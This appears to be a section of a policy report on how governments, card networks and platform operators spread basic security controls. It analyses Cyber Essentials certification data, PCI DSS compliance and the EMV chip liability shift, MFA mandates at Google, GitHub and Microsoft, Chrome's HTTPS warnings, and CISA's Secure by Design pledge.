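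In early 2024 the scheme had more than 900 assessors, who had issued 41,199 certificates across its two levels in the previous 12 months, or about 46 each. It has avoided CMMC's shortage of assessors largely because reading a questionnaire takes less work than inspecting a network, but an assessor reading a questionnaire may not notice a wrong answer.

The government began requiring Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts less than four months after launching the scheme. The Cabinet Office's *Procurement Policy Note 09/14* (2014) applied to central government contracts advertised after 1 October 2014, mainly those that involved personal information or certain IT products and services. The current notice, PPN 014, covers purchases begun since 24 February 2025. Suppliers must show before the contract is awarded that they hold a certificate or have equivalent controls, according to Procurement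 Pathway's *PPN 014 (PA 2023)*. The requirement is deliberately narrow, and the law firm Blake Morgan noted in *PPN09/23 new guidance from the Cabinet Office* that the previous version told buyers not to apply it routinely to every contract.

### Adding a requirement at renewal

The latest requirements, version 3.3, took effect on 27 April 2026. The scheme already included multi-factor authentication (MFA), but a firm that hasn't turned it on for its cloud services now fails automatically, according to Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics*. A firm that installs critical updates late also fails automatically. Firms can't avoid the MFA rule by leaving a service out of the assessment, because the assessment must now include every online service that stores or processes company data, as *Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026* explains.

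Firms renew their certificates every year, so a new requirement spreads quickly among those already in the scheme. IASME, which runs the scheme, announced many of the changes in November 2025. Firms that opened an assessment account before 27 April 2026 had six months to certify under the old rules, according to IASME's *Important Update*. The last certificates under those rules should therefore expire around October 2027, less than two years after the announcement.

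### How far the scheme has spread

Growth was slow at first. Certifiers issued eight basic certificates in June 2014, the month of the launch, according to BIS's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Certifications* (2015), a release by the business ministry of the time. By January 2017 they were issuing about 500 a month. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reproduces the government's figures since mid-2023. In the table below, the totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of quarterly figures, while those for 2026 come from the government's annual tables, which differ slightly from the sum of the quarters:

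| Year to June | Certificates issued | Of which also Plus | Growth in certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32,933 | 10,513 | – |
| 2025 | 38,583 | 12,463 | 17% |
| 2026 | 46,245 | 15,185 | 20% |

Large firms are far more likely to hold a certificate than small ones. The last column comes from the 2025/2026 breaches survey by DSIT and the Home Office.

| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | UK businesses | Certificates per 100 businesses | Businesses that had heard of the scheme |
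|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 16,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10–49 | 16,237 | 220,085 | 7.4 | 25% |
| 50–249 | 9,151 | 38,435 | 23.8 | 56% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 8,335 | 51.6 | 64% |
| All | 46,245 | 1,417,730 | 3.3 | 17% |

These rates probably overstate coverage, because one company can hold several certificates and some certificates belong to charities and public bodies, which the count of businesses excludes.

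The survey's overall figure is higher, at 5%, but it relies on businesses' own reports. That would be about 71,000 businesses, far more than the number of certificates, so some respondents were probably mistaken or had let their certificates lapse. Another 18% didn't know whether their organisation followed Cyber Essentials or ISO 27001, an international security standard. For large businesses, the survey figure of 35% is lower than the certificate rate, but only 155 of them took part. The certificate records are more reliable, and they show coverage of about 3%.

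CyberSmart, which sells certification services, estimates that organisations renew between 85% and 90% of certificates. In the latest year about 12,400 certificates were new and roughly 4,800 lapsed, so the total rose by about 7,600. The scheme will reach one in ten businesses with employees in almost 13 years if it keeps adding that many a year, or in about six if the total keeps growing by a fifth each year.

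### What certified organisations changed

In late 2023, as part of the government's evaluation, the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never had one. It then interviewed 33 of the certified organisations. Certifiers forwarded many of the survey invitations, so organisations that liked the scheme may have been more likely to respond. The researchers also did not match the two survey groups closely.

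Among the certified organisations, 76% said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls, and 71% agreed that the scheme had made their whole organisation take security more seriously. About half of those interviewed said the process had revealed weaknesses. One large company learned that it had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their supported life, and a small business discovered open network ports that it had never thought about.

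The survey also asked how fully these organisations would have adopted each control if they had never been certified. On a scale of one to ten, the average answers ranged from 8.4 for secure configuration, user access and updates to 9.2 for firewalls. Taken literally, these scores mean that certification made little difference to their controls. DSIT suspects that respondents overestimated what they would have done, and the interviews support this. But certification could matter even if the scores are accurate. An uncertified firm that updates 90% of its computers might correctly give itself a nine and still be open to attack through the rest, so most of the benefit of certification may come from finding those remaining computers.

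The most common main reason for first getting certified was a contract requirement, chosen by 35% of respondents. Another 17% cited a customer's requirement, and only 16% mainly wanted better security. DSIT's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but the answer respondents chose was "a contract requirement", which could include private contracts. In application records for the year to June 2026, applicants cited a government contract for 11% of certificates and a commercial contract for 12%. These records include renewals, so some firms may have first certified because of a contract and given a different reason when they renewed.

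### Whether the five controls stop attacks

The main technical evidence comes from two studies by Such and colleagues at Lancaster University, which DSIT summarises. In 2015 they assessed whether the five controls would counter each of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of the flaws, and none were mitigated without the controls.

In 2019 the researchers looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors and identified 137 flaws that applied to at least one of them. The Cyber Essentials controls fully mitigated 69% of the flaws, partly mitigated 29% and did not mitigate 1.5%. The share at least partly mitigated, 98%, is close to the earlier result, but a partly mitigated flaw may still let an attacker in.

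These results show what the controls can do when a firm applies them properly, but not how many certified firms do so. A count of flaws is also a poor guide to attacks that deceive people. Phishing was the most disruptive attack for 69% of the businesses and charities that reported one in the latest breaches survey, and none of the five controls can stop an employee from paying a fake invoice.

### The claim about insurance

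In October 2024 a minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. The speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, attributed the figure to "recent insurance data" and presented it as proof that the scheme works. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had earlier given a figure of 80%, which came from comparing claims made in 2022 by certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy.

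If the 92% figure comes from a similar comparison, differences between the organisations might explain it, though differences in cover can't. In the 2023 breaches survey, 66% of businesses using Cyber Essentials had a formal incident response plan, compared with 18% of other businesses, and 59% had boards with security training, compared with 15%. The scheme's five controls include neither incident planning nor board training, so firms that get certified are probably better run in other ways and might have made fewer claims even without certification.

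Selection would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole gap, because certified firms would need to have only a twelfth of the other firms' risk even without the certificate. Suppose careful firms make claims a third as often as careless ones, and 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are. Selection alone would then halve certified firms' claim rate relative to the others', and certification would still have to cut the remaining claims by 84% to produce the published figure.

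Chance could also affect the comparison, because few firms make a cyber claim in any year. If uncertified firms made 25 claims in a year and an equal number of certified firms made two, the certified firms would have made 92% fewer. But a certified group whose true average was five claims a year, or 80% fewer, would still make two or fewer in about one year out of eight.

How organisations use insurance may also exaggerate the effect. Some certified organisations get a cyber policy automatically with their certificate, and a firm that never chose its policy may not think to claim on it. But some uncertified firms have the same controls, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. In the evaluation, 12% of organisations that had never been certified said they met all five controls.

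The figure is therefore encouraging but not proof. The government could make it much more useful by publishing the number of claims and policies in each group, broken down by firm size and sector. An even better test would use difference in differences to compare firms that had to get certified for a contract with similar firms that didn't.

A large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports a fall of about 80% in security incidents. The company asked its whole network, so selection is a smaller problem than if firms had volunteered, though other changes at the same time may have contributed to the fall. In the evaluation, however, only 8% of certified organisations had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to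 tell.

### Why most firms stay out

Most businesses have never heard of Cyber Essentials, but low awareness only partly explains why so few are certified. Among the smallest firms, 14% know of the scheme and about 1.4% hold a certificate, or one in ten of those that know of it. If all of the smallest firms knew of the scheme and one in ten signed up, only about 10% would be certified.

A firm that wants a government contract has a strong sales incentive to get certified, but a local shop has almost none. Private customers seldom ask for certification, and only 3% of businesses require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials. One medium-sized company told the breaches survey's interviewers that it had bought customer management software that didn't support MFA, even though an employee had pointed this out beforehand.

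Certified organisations generally consider the scheme affordable, but in interviews they complained most often about the cost of the changes they had to make to pass, which comes on top of the assessment fee. A manufacturer told the breaches survey's interviewers that its machines rely on old software that wouldn't comply. Several certified organisations also said that renewal was becoming harder each year, perhaps because the requirements keep changing. Stricter rules make the certificate more valuable to buyers, but they may also drive away the weaker firms that need it most. The renewal rate fell to 85% between April and June 2026, the lowest in the series, as the new MFA rule came in. This is only one quarter of data, and many firms could still use the old rules, so the next few releases will be a better test of the rule's effect.

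Many firms also see no need for outside checks. Among organisations that had never been certified, 92% were confident they were protected against a common, unsophisticated attack, compared with 97% of certified ones. Few of the uncertified organisations have had anyone test their protection, though some may be right to be confident.

### Ways to reach more suppliers

In February 2026 the government launched a campaign to persuade smaller firms to use the scheme (Computer Weekly, 2026). Advertising can raise awareness, but it gives firms no new reason to act. Of the businesses that remembered seeing government security guidance, 46% said they had done nothing in response, up from 39% a year earlier. A certified organisation told the evaluators that the government's approach of "asking nicely" was not working.

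Requiring certification in more government contracts would give only a small number of additional firms a reason to certify. Applicants cited government contracts for about 5,300 certificates in the latest year, and doubling that number would raise coverage by less than half a percentage point. The effect would be larger if main contractors had to pass the requirement down to their own suppliers, but small subcontractors would need time to prepare. The Ministry of Defence has a separate certification scheme for its suppliers. Where firms lower in the supply chain need the scheme's higher levels, the ministry wants contractors to schedule those certifications for after 31 December 2026, according to *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026).

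Fewer than 1% of certified organisations gave the free insurance that comes with certification as their main reason for first getting certified. They rated the policy 6.6 out of ten, which suggests that many value it once they have it. Demands from insurers also prompt few certifications at present, accounting for about 2% of certificates in the latest year.

Large private buyers could do the most to expand the scheme. The share of large businesses that require Cyber Essentials from suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year, according to DSIT and the Home Office. The UK has about 8,300 large businesses. If each persuaded ten small suppliers to get certified, with no supplier counted twice, the number of certificates would almost triple.

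In May 2026 the government invited firms to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge (DSIT, 2026). Signatories promise to check which of their suppliers hold Cyber Essentials and to require it where the risk warrants it. Each company judges that risk for itself, so a signatory could keep its promise while requiring certification from very few suppliers. Buyers that want small suppliers to get certified could start with those that handle sensitive data or can log in to the buyer's systems, and help pay for the changes they need to make to qualify.

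## Writing security into payment card contracts

A merchant that accepts cards agrees to security rules set by Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks, even where no law requires them. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) gives merchants a long list of controls to maintain. The US chip-card liability shift of October 2015 instead let merchants keep their old terminals, but made those that did liable for counterfeit-card fraud.

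### How a contract replaces a statute

Most merchants sign a contract with an acquirer, the bank that handles their card payments, and the acquirer has its own contract with the card networks. If a merchant doesn't comply with PCI DSS, the network can fine the acquirer, which normally passes the cost on to the merchant. Many acquirers also charge small merchants a fee until the merchants show that they comply. After a breach, a network can bill the acquirer for fraud losses and replacement cards. An acquirer can also stop processing a merchant's payments.

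Visa released the first version of the standard in December 2004, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. Five card networks set up a council in 2006 to maintain it, but each network still enforces it separately. The standard has 12 main requirements, which include encryption, patching, access control, logging and regular security tests.

How a merchant proves compliance depends mainly on how many card payments it takes. The largest merchants need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by an outside firm that the council has approved. Most others complete a self-assessment questionnaire, which is shorter for merchants with simpler payment systems. Merchants whose payment systems can be reached from the internet generally also need a quarterly scan by an approved company.

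The table shows the levels Visa uses in the US, with the share of merchants that had validated their compliance. The 2015 figures come from Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status*.

| Level | Visa payments a year | Merchants in 2015 | Share of Visa payments | End of 2006 | End of 2007 | June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | 476 | 50% | 36% | 77% | 95% |
| 2 | 1–6 million | 1,088 | 13% | 15% | 62% | 93% |
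| 3 | 20,000–1 million, online | 3,586 | Under 5% | – | 54% | 67% |
| 4 | All others | About 5 million | 32% | – | – | "Moderate" |

### What the fines achieved

The standard spread slowly for its first two years. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine acquirers $25,000 a month for each Level 1 merchant that had not validated its compliance by 30 September 2007, and $5,000 for each Level 2 merchant that had not done so by the end of 2007. It also offered better prices to those that complied.

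Level 1 compliance was 36% when Visa made the announcement and 40% in July 2007. It had reached 65% by the deadline, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Reports Mid-Sized Merchants Are Making PCI Progress*, and was 77% three months later. Merchants must have started much of this work before July, because the figures count only those that had finished, but the timing still suggests that the deadline mattered. Some of the increase may instead be due to the breach at the retailer TJX, which became public in January 2007 and exposed more than 90 million cards.

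The fine was modest for a large retailer. It was $300,000 a year, or at most five cents for each Visa payment a Level 1 merchant took. But it recurred every month, whether or not anyone attacked the merchant.

Visa set no such deadline for the smallest merchants. According to Digital Transactions, more than 200 US acquirers submitted the plans Visa told them to prepare for these merchants, but one payments executive guessed that fewer than 10% of the merchants had validated their compliance. Visa tried to reach them through their software instead. From October 2008, acquirers could take on a new small merchant only if it complied with PCI DSS or used payment software that met Visa's security rules, according to a Visa bulletin (2007). The rule let Visa influence thousands of shops through a much smaller number of software makers, but it didn't cover acquirers' existing customers.

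### Why full compliance fell

Visa's figures show whether a merchant passed its yearly validation. Verizon, whose assessors work for organisations around the world, measures how many have every required control in place at an interim check, some months before the final assessment. Nearly all of the organisations it checks had passed a validation before. In 2015, 95% of Visa's Level 1 merchants had validated compliance, but only 48.4% of the organisations in Verizon's data passed the interim check. The two groups differ, but much of the gap probably comes from controls that lapse after the assessor leaves.

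Full compliance at the interim check had been rising. The failure rate was 92.5% in Verizon's 2013 report and 80% in its 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions. Full compliance peaked in 2016 and then fell:

| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
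| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Information Security Buzz's *Payments security compliance continues it's downward trend, finds Verizon report* (2020) says that Verizon blamed the fall in compliance on business leaders' lack of long-term security strategy. It's hard to see why leaders would have become so much worse at strategy within three years. New requirements may explain part of the fall, since version 3.2 of the card security standard (PCI DSS), published in April 2016, added several, including rules on multi-factor authentication. For 2023, Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4 took up staff time and brought more scrutiny of existing controls.

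A larger share of organisations failed in 2023 than in 2016, but they were missing far fewer controls on average. Organisations that passed had no controls missing, so the whole average gap comes from those that failed. Those organisations were missing about 13% of their controls on average in 2016 (5.8% / 44.6%) and about 5% in 2023 (4.5% / 85.7%). As with the US government's logging rules, a test that requires perfection can make security seem to be collapsing when most controls are still in place.

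The last figures also come from only a few dozen organisations. Verizon's percentages for 2023 are consistent with a sample of about 63 organisations, nine of which passed, and those for 2022 with a sample of about 34. Even if the 63 were a random sample, the true rate for 2023 could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. Verizon says the pandemic reduced the number of reports in 2021 and 2022.

In 2023, 90.5% of organisations met every rule on encrypting card data in transit, but only 47.6% met every rule on testing their security regularly. Testing had the lowest full compliance of the 12 requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. Encryption mostly takes one large effort, while tests have to be repeated. A yearly assessment gives organisations a reason to catch up just before the assessor arrives.

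### Three years to adopt version 4

The council published version 4 in March 2022 and retired the previous version two years later, but it did not make many of the new requirements mandatory until 31 March 2025. One of these extends MFA from administrators and remote access to almost everyone who logs in over a network to the systems that handle card data. Another requires merchants to list and authorise the scripts that run on their payment pages, because attackers increasingly use such scripts to steal card details as customers type them.

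Organisations therefore had three years' notice of the wider MFA rule, which came nine years after the first MFA additions in version 3.2. The card networks can set rules without legislation, but a standard that applies to every business that takes cards has to give the slowest ones time to comply. Even so, some organisations were still working on the move to version 4 after the March 2024 deadline. Verizon's series ends in 2023, so it can't show how many met the 2025 deadline.

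### Making merchants pay for counterfeit fraud

A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a unique code for each payment, which makes a copy nearly useless. The UK had almost completed its move to chips by 2006, but the US networks didn't announce their plans until 2011 and 2012.

The card networks gave US merchants a financial incentive to buy chip terminals but did not order them to. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) describe the incentive in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. The bank that issued a card had generally paid for fraud in shops. From 1 October 2015, the merchant paid for counterfeit fraud if the customer's card had a chip and the merchant's terminal couldn't read it. If both sides had chip technology, or neither did, the issuer still paid. When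 the merchant is liable, the issuer recovers the money through a chargeback, in which the merchant's payment processor takes the amount out of the merchant's account.

The liability shift soon raised merchants' fraud losses on magnetic-stripe payments. In the year to September 2014, merchants lost 1.02 basis points of their in-person sales to fraud, or about one cent per $100. In the year after the shift, they lost 9.24 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. Total fraud rates on magnetic-stripe payments hadn't risen, so the increase came mainly from moving losses to merchants.

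This invented example shows how the shift could change a merchant's decision. A shop takes $500,000 a year in card payments at the counter. A chip terminal costs $1,500, including installation and certification, or $300 a year over its five-year life. Counterfeit cards cause $450 of fraud a year at the shop, and the terminal would stop all of it. Before the shift, the shop pays $50 of this and card issuers pay the other $400.

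| Yearly cost to the shop | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old terminal | $50 | $450 |
| Buy a chip terminal | $300 | $300 |

Before the liability shift, the shop would lose $250 a year by upgrading its terminal, even though the upgrade would save the shop and the issuers $150 between them. After the shift, the shop gains the whole $150 because it bears the losses that result from its choice of terminal.

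A café with $100,000 in annual sales and a fraud rate of three basis points would lose only $30 a year, so it would keep its old terminal. Some real merchants, such as convenience stores with an average sale of $6, also considered fraud cheaper than an upgrade, according to eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover*. Hayashi and colleagues found that chip payments made up 46% of in-person sales at grocery stores and 32% at department stores, where magnetic-stripe fraud was expensive, but only 13% at restaurants, where it cost much less.

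### How quickly merchants switched

Retailers had more than three years' notice of the liability shift but had replaced less than a quarter of their 12 million terminals when it took effect, according to eWeek's *EMV Liability Shift Still Leaves Missing Pieces*. About 392,000 merchant locations accepted Visa chip cards in September 2015. By June 2019, 3.7 million did, or 80% of US storefronts, Visa (2019) reported. Most merchants therefore switched only after they became liable for the losses.

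Some of the delay was outside merchants' control. Visa and Mastercard only began to reach agreements with the smaller US debit networks in February 2014, and a terminal couldn't process chip payments until it was certified. Small and medium-sized merchants that had bought terminals but were waiting for certification still had to pay for fraud. Visa responded in July 2016 by stopping chargebacks for counterfeit fraud under $25, and later capped the number of chargebacks per account. This was fairer to merchants that were waiting, but it also removed most of the pressure on shops with small transactions that had never tried to upgrade.

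The networks delayed the liability shift for gas stations until at least October 2020. In the first year after the shift took effect for other merchants, chips accounted for 1% of in-person card sales at gas stations, compared with 26% across all merchants. Fuel pumps are harder to replace than countertop terminals, which may explain part of the gap. The delay seems to have attracted criminals, as gas stations' losses rose from 1.31 to 5.29 basis points even though their liability hadn't changed.

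### What happened to fraud

Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) estimate in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by about $400 million but barely changed as a share of card spending. Some of the online increase would have happened without chips because people were shopping online more, but online fraud also grew in many other countries after they adopted chips.

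The longer-term effect on counterfeit fraud is disputed. Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019 the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded and by 62% across all US merchants. The first figure overstates the effect of upgrading, since merchants with the most fraud had the most reason to upgrade. The second is less open to this objection because it covers all merchants.

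But Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found no lasting decline in counterfeit fraud for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The rate fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. Visa's figures include credit cards and end two years earlier, so the two accounts may both be right. The debit rate on these networks fell again between 2021 and 2023, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), but stayed above the rate on the networks that traditionally use PINs. In France and Australia, the counterfeit rate was around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

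Hayashi suggests that one cause is the magnetic stripe, which US cards still carried. Criminals can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and many terminals then read the stripe instead. The issuer generally pays for this fraud, so a merchant that has bought a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the card.

The US also didn't require PINs on most chip cards, and a chip alone doesn't stop a thief from using the real card. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on the same networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points.

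### A checklist or a reallocated loss

The liability shift did more than PCI DSS to spread a specific control, especially among small merchants. It helped bring chip terminals to millions of shops that Visa had never managed to check under that standard. It needed no assessors, because each payment record shows whether the terminal read the chip. A merchant can let its controls lapse after passing a yearly assessment, but it has to use a chip terminal to claim the protection that comes with one. The networks also didn't have to decide whether an upgrade was worthwhile for each shop.

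PCI DSS covers risks that the liability shift can't. If criminals steal card numbers from one retailer and use them at another, the payment record doesn't show where the numbers came from. The first retailer may therefore avoid most of the loss unless investigators trace the theft back to it. PCI DSS requires that retailer to protect the data anyway, and its ban on storing certain data seems to have worked well. By the end of 2007, 99% of large and medium-sized US merchants had confirmed that they didn't store prohibited data such as the contents of the magnetic stripe, the kind of data that hackers took from TJX. It is much harder to say how much fraud the other requirements prevented, and some merchants suffered breaches after passing their assessments.

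Shifting a loss to another party also works only if that party can prevent it at a reasonable cost. Merchants have long been liable for most online fraud, but it has kept growing. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts fraud losses across all debit payments from the large issuers it covers at 7.8 basis points in 2011 and 17.6 in 2023. Merchants' share of those losses rose from 38.3% to 49.9% over the same period.

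Both rules were enforceable because of how card payments work. A few networks control access to most customers, so a merchant can't easily avoid their terms by switching to a competitor. Visa can supervise a couple of hundred acquirers and leave them to deal with millions of merchants. Payments also pass through the acquirer every day, so it can easily collect a fine or a chargeback without going to court.

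The threat to cut a merchant off is strongest against small merchants, which need the card networks far more than the networks need them. It is less credible against the 476 largest merchants, which accounted for half of Visa's US transactions in 2015. A monthly fine was a more credible threat to those merchants, and Visa could keep charging it without losing their business.

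## Platform operators that require stronger login and encryption

A company that runs a login service or a web browser can change its product, whereas card networks have to fine or cut off merchants that ignore their rules. A login service can require a second proof of identity, and a browser can show a warning before an unencrypted page loads. The company needs no separate report or audit, because its own systems show which accounts use a second proof of identity and which connections are encrypted.

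Google began requiring stronger logins in 2021, and GitHub and Microsoft followed. Google also uses its Chrome browser to spread encryption.

### Google's automatic enrolment

Google offered two-step verification, its form of MFA, for years before it began turning the feature on for users who hadn't asked for it. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* set two targets for the end of 2021: to enrol another 150 million users automatically and to require 2 million YouTube creators to turn it on. In February 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had passed both targets and that account compromises had fallen by 50% among those users.

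This effect is much smaller than the 99% that Meyer and colleagues estimated for Microsoft's business accounts. Google's other defences may already have stopped many password attacks. It is also unclear which groups Google compared. Kim describes a decrease among enrolled users, while 9to5Google quotes the company as comparing them with users who were not enrolled. Google chose whom to enrol, so the two groups may have faced different risks from the start.

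Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted that Google didn't disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised. Halving the rate would protect 75,000 of the 150 million users each year if attackers had been taking over one account in 1,000 annually, but only 7,500 if they had been taking over one in 10,000.

### GitHub's requirement for developers

GitHub hosts software projects, and an attacker who takes over a developer's account can slip malicious code into programs that many organisations install. In May 2022 GitHub announced that everyone who contributes code would need two-factor authentication (2FA) by the end of 2023. At the time, about 16.5% of its active users had it, according to BestHub's *Why GitHub Is Mandating Two-Factor Authentication for All Contributors by End‑2023*.

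GitHub began enforcing its two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement in March 2023. Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year turned 2FA on, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). GitHub doesn't say how many of the rest had abandoned their accounts and how many lost access to accounts they still wanted.

Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54% in relative terms. If it started near 16.5%, it ended at about 25%, though this is a rough estimate because the 54% and 16.5% figures cover slightly different groups. GitHub published no figures on account takeovers.

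Support requests about 2FA fell by a third, although more people were using it. If the 54% rise applies to the same users, requests per user fell by more than half:

(1 − 0.33) / 1.54 = 0.43

GitHub credits its preparation, which included redesigning the enrolment process and automating much of account recovery. It also asked users to check their settings 28 days after enrolling, which helped 25% of them correct a mistake or replace a lost second factor before they lost access to their accounts.

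### Microsoft's requirement for administrators

In August 2024 Microsoft announced that customers would need multifactor authentication (MFA) to manage anything on Azure, its cloud service. An attacker with an administrator's account could delete a company's servers or copy its data. Microsoft started with the websites that administrators use and left command-line tools and other software for later.

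| What requires MFA | Original start | Actual start | Latest date to which customers could postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's administration websites | October 2024 | October 2024 | 30 September 2025 |
| Command-line tools and other management software | Early 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

CRN's *Microsoft Details Phased Mandatory MFA Rollout For Azure Users* gives the original date for the second phase. That phase is harder for customers who run automated scripts through ordinary user accounts, because a script can't respond to an MFA prompt. Microsoft advises these customers to move their scripts to special accounts for software, which often means rewriting the scripts.

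Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* reports that enforcement on the main website had reached 100% of tenants (customers' separate areas in its cloud) by March 2025. Some customers could still postpone it for another six months, so the figure may describe the progress of the rollout rather than the share of tenants that had to comply. Microsoft supports the policy with its general research on multifactor authentication but does not compare compromises before and after enforcement.

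Microsoft is trying to replace weak forms of MFA. On 1 September 2026 it began making passkeys the default in Entra ID, its login service for organisations. A passkey is a phishing-resistant credential that a user keeps on a device or in a password manager. People who receive codes by text message or voice call now see a prompt to register a passkey. On 1 February 2027 Microsoft will stop delivering those codes itself (Microsoft, 2026).

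An organisation that still wants text or voice codes can buy delivery from a telecom company. This makes the weaker method more expensive and less convenient without banning it. Microsoft says people who use these codes will also have to register a passkey after that date and cannot opt out. But if an account accepts either method, an attacker can still target the code.

### Chrome's warnings about unencrypted pages

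Web pages travel over HTTP, which is unencrypted, or over its encrypted version, HTTPS. Chrome labels HTTP pages "Not Secure", which gives a site's owner a reason to switch before visitors lose trust in it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off.

Without a comparison group, no one can tell how much of the increase came from warnings. The certificates that public sites need for HTTPS are now free and easy to get, which must also have helped. Counting page loads gives popular sites more weight, so the share could rise quickly while many small sites stayed on HTTP.

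The label evidently wasn't enough to persuade the remaining sites. It also appears only after the page has loaded, when an attacker on the network may already have read or changed the page. In October 2026 Chrome therefore began asking users for permission before it first connects to a public HTTP site. It asks again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks.

People tend to ignore warnings they see all the time, so Google waited to put insecure sites behind a permission prompt in Chrome until the prompt would rarely appear. In early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

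Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Thompson and colleagues found that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them, but it "simply has not received attention". Many used HTTP only for addresses that immediately redirected visitors to an HTTPS page. A warning works well against this kind of delay because it gives managers a reason to do a small job they have overlooked.

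### Rolling out a requirement

The four rollouts suggest a procedure that other operators could follow:

1. Choose the users whose accounts could do the most damage. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) lists people who published packages, administered organisations or contributed to critical projects.
2. Test the change on a small scale. Chrome tried its new warning on a small percentage of users, then turned it on for more than a billion who had chosen extra protection, and only then for everyone.
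3. Give notice where people will see it. GitHub used emails and a banner on its site, as Contrast Security describes. Microsoft also let administrators find out in advance which operations the new rule would block.
4. Provide a way back in. A user with two second factors can lose one and still log in. Microsoft requires MFA even for emergency accounts, so customers have to set it up on those before they need them.
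5. Enforce the rule one group at a time. After each group, GitHub planned to measure how many people enrolled successfully, how many lost access and recovered it, and how many asked for help.

Enforcing a login requirement in stages limits how many people get locked out at once, which matters on a large platform because even a small failure rate affects many users. If an operator enforces multi-factor authentication for 10 million users at once and 1% get locked out, 100,000 people need help in the same week. If the operator instead splits users into ten equal groups, 10,000 people in the first group would get locked out, and the operator could fix the cause before continuing.

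### What operators can't reach

An operator can enforce a control only on its own product. Microsoft's MFA requirement covers people who manage Azure but not people who use the applications that customers run on it. A hospital's Azure administrators may therefore need MFA while its patient portal, also hosted on Azure, accepts a password alone. The requirement also doesn't cover an old server on the hospital's premises that has its own login.

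Chrome makes a similar exception for private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of home networks share the same addresses, so nobody can prove ownership of one, and a router's owner can't easily get a trusted certificate for it. The exception is reasonable for most homes because an attacker would usually have to be on the same local network to exploit the unencrypted connection. It is more worrying inside a company, where an intruder may already have reached that network.

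Operators also have a commercial reason to accept weaker controls, because they may lose customers who get locked out. A strict rule could lock out people without a suitable phone or computer. GitHub still allows text-message codes for people who can't use anything else, though it cut text messages' share of second factors by almost 25% in a year by steering users towards better options.

### The power of a few companies

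Scripting News' *Wednesday, December 2, 2026* (2026), a post on a long-running blog, objects that Chrome now warns readers away from old HTTP pages that were normal when they were published. Its author argues that Google has no right to judge other people's sites and, unlike a president, can't be voted out. He also says that the site itself is secure. This doesn't answer Google's technical case, because an attacker can alter even a harmless HTTP page on its way to the reader. His point about accountability is stronger, because site owners had no vote on the change and an old archive may have nobody left to update it.

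Google can also give less notice than most governments. In early December 2026 it announced that Chrome intends to reject certain website certificates from 15 March 2027, because a future quantum computer could forge the signatures behind them. Site owners who don't replace these certificates will lose visitors, who will see a full-page warning, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). They have little more than three months, compared with the 174 days that FedRAMP gave cloud providers when it brought its deadline forward. Google contacted the organisations that issue the certificates, and replacing one is often a small job, but site owners who miss the news can't ask a regulator for an extension.

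### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

Governments can use operators' power by asking them to change their products. CISA tried this in May 2024 by launching its Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies. The companies promised to work for a year towards measurable progress on seven goals, including wider use of MFA, an end to default passwords, more patching by customers and the removal of whole classes of software flaws.

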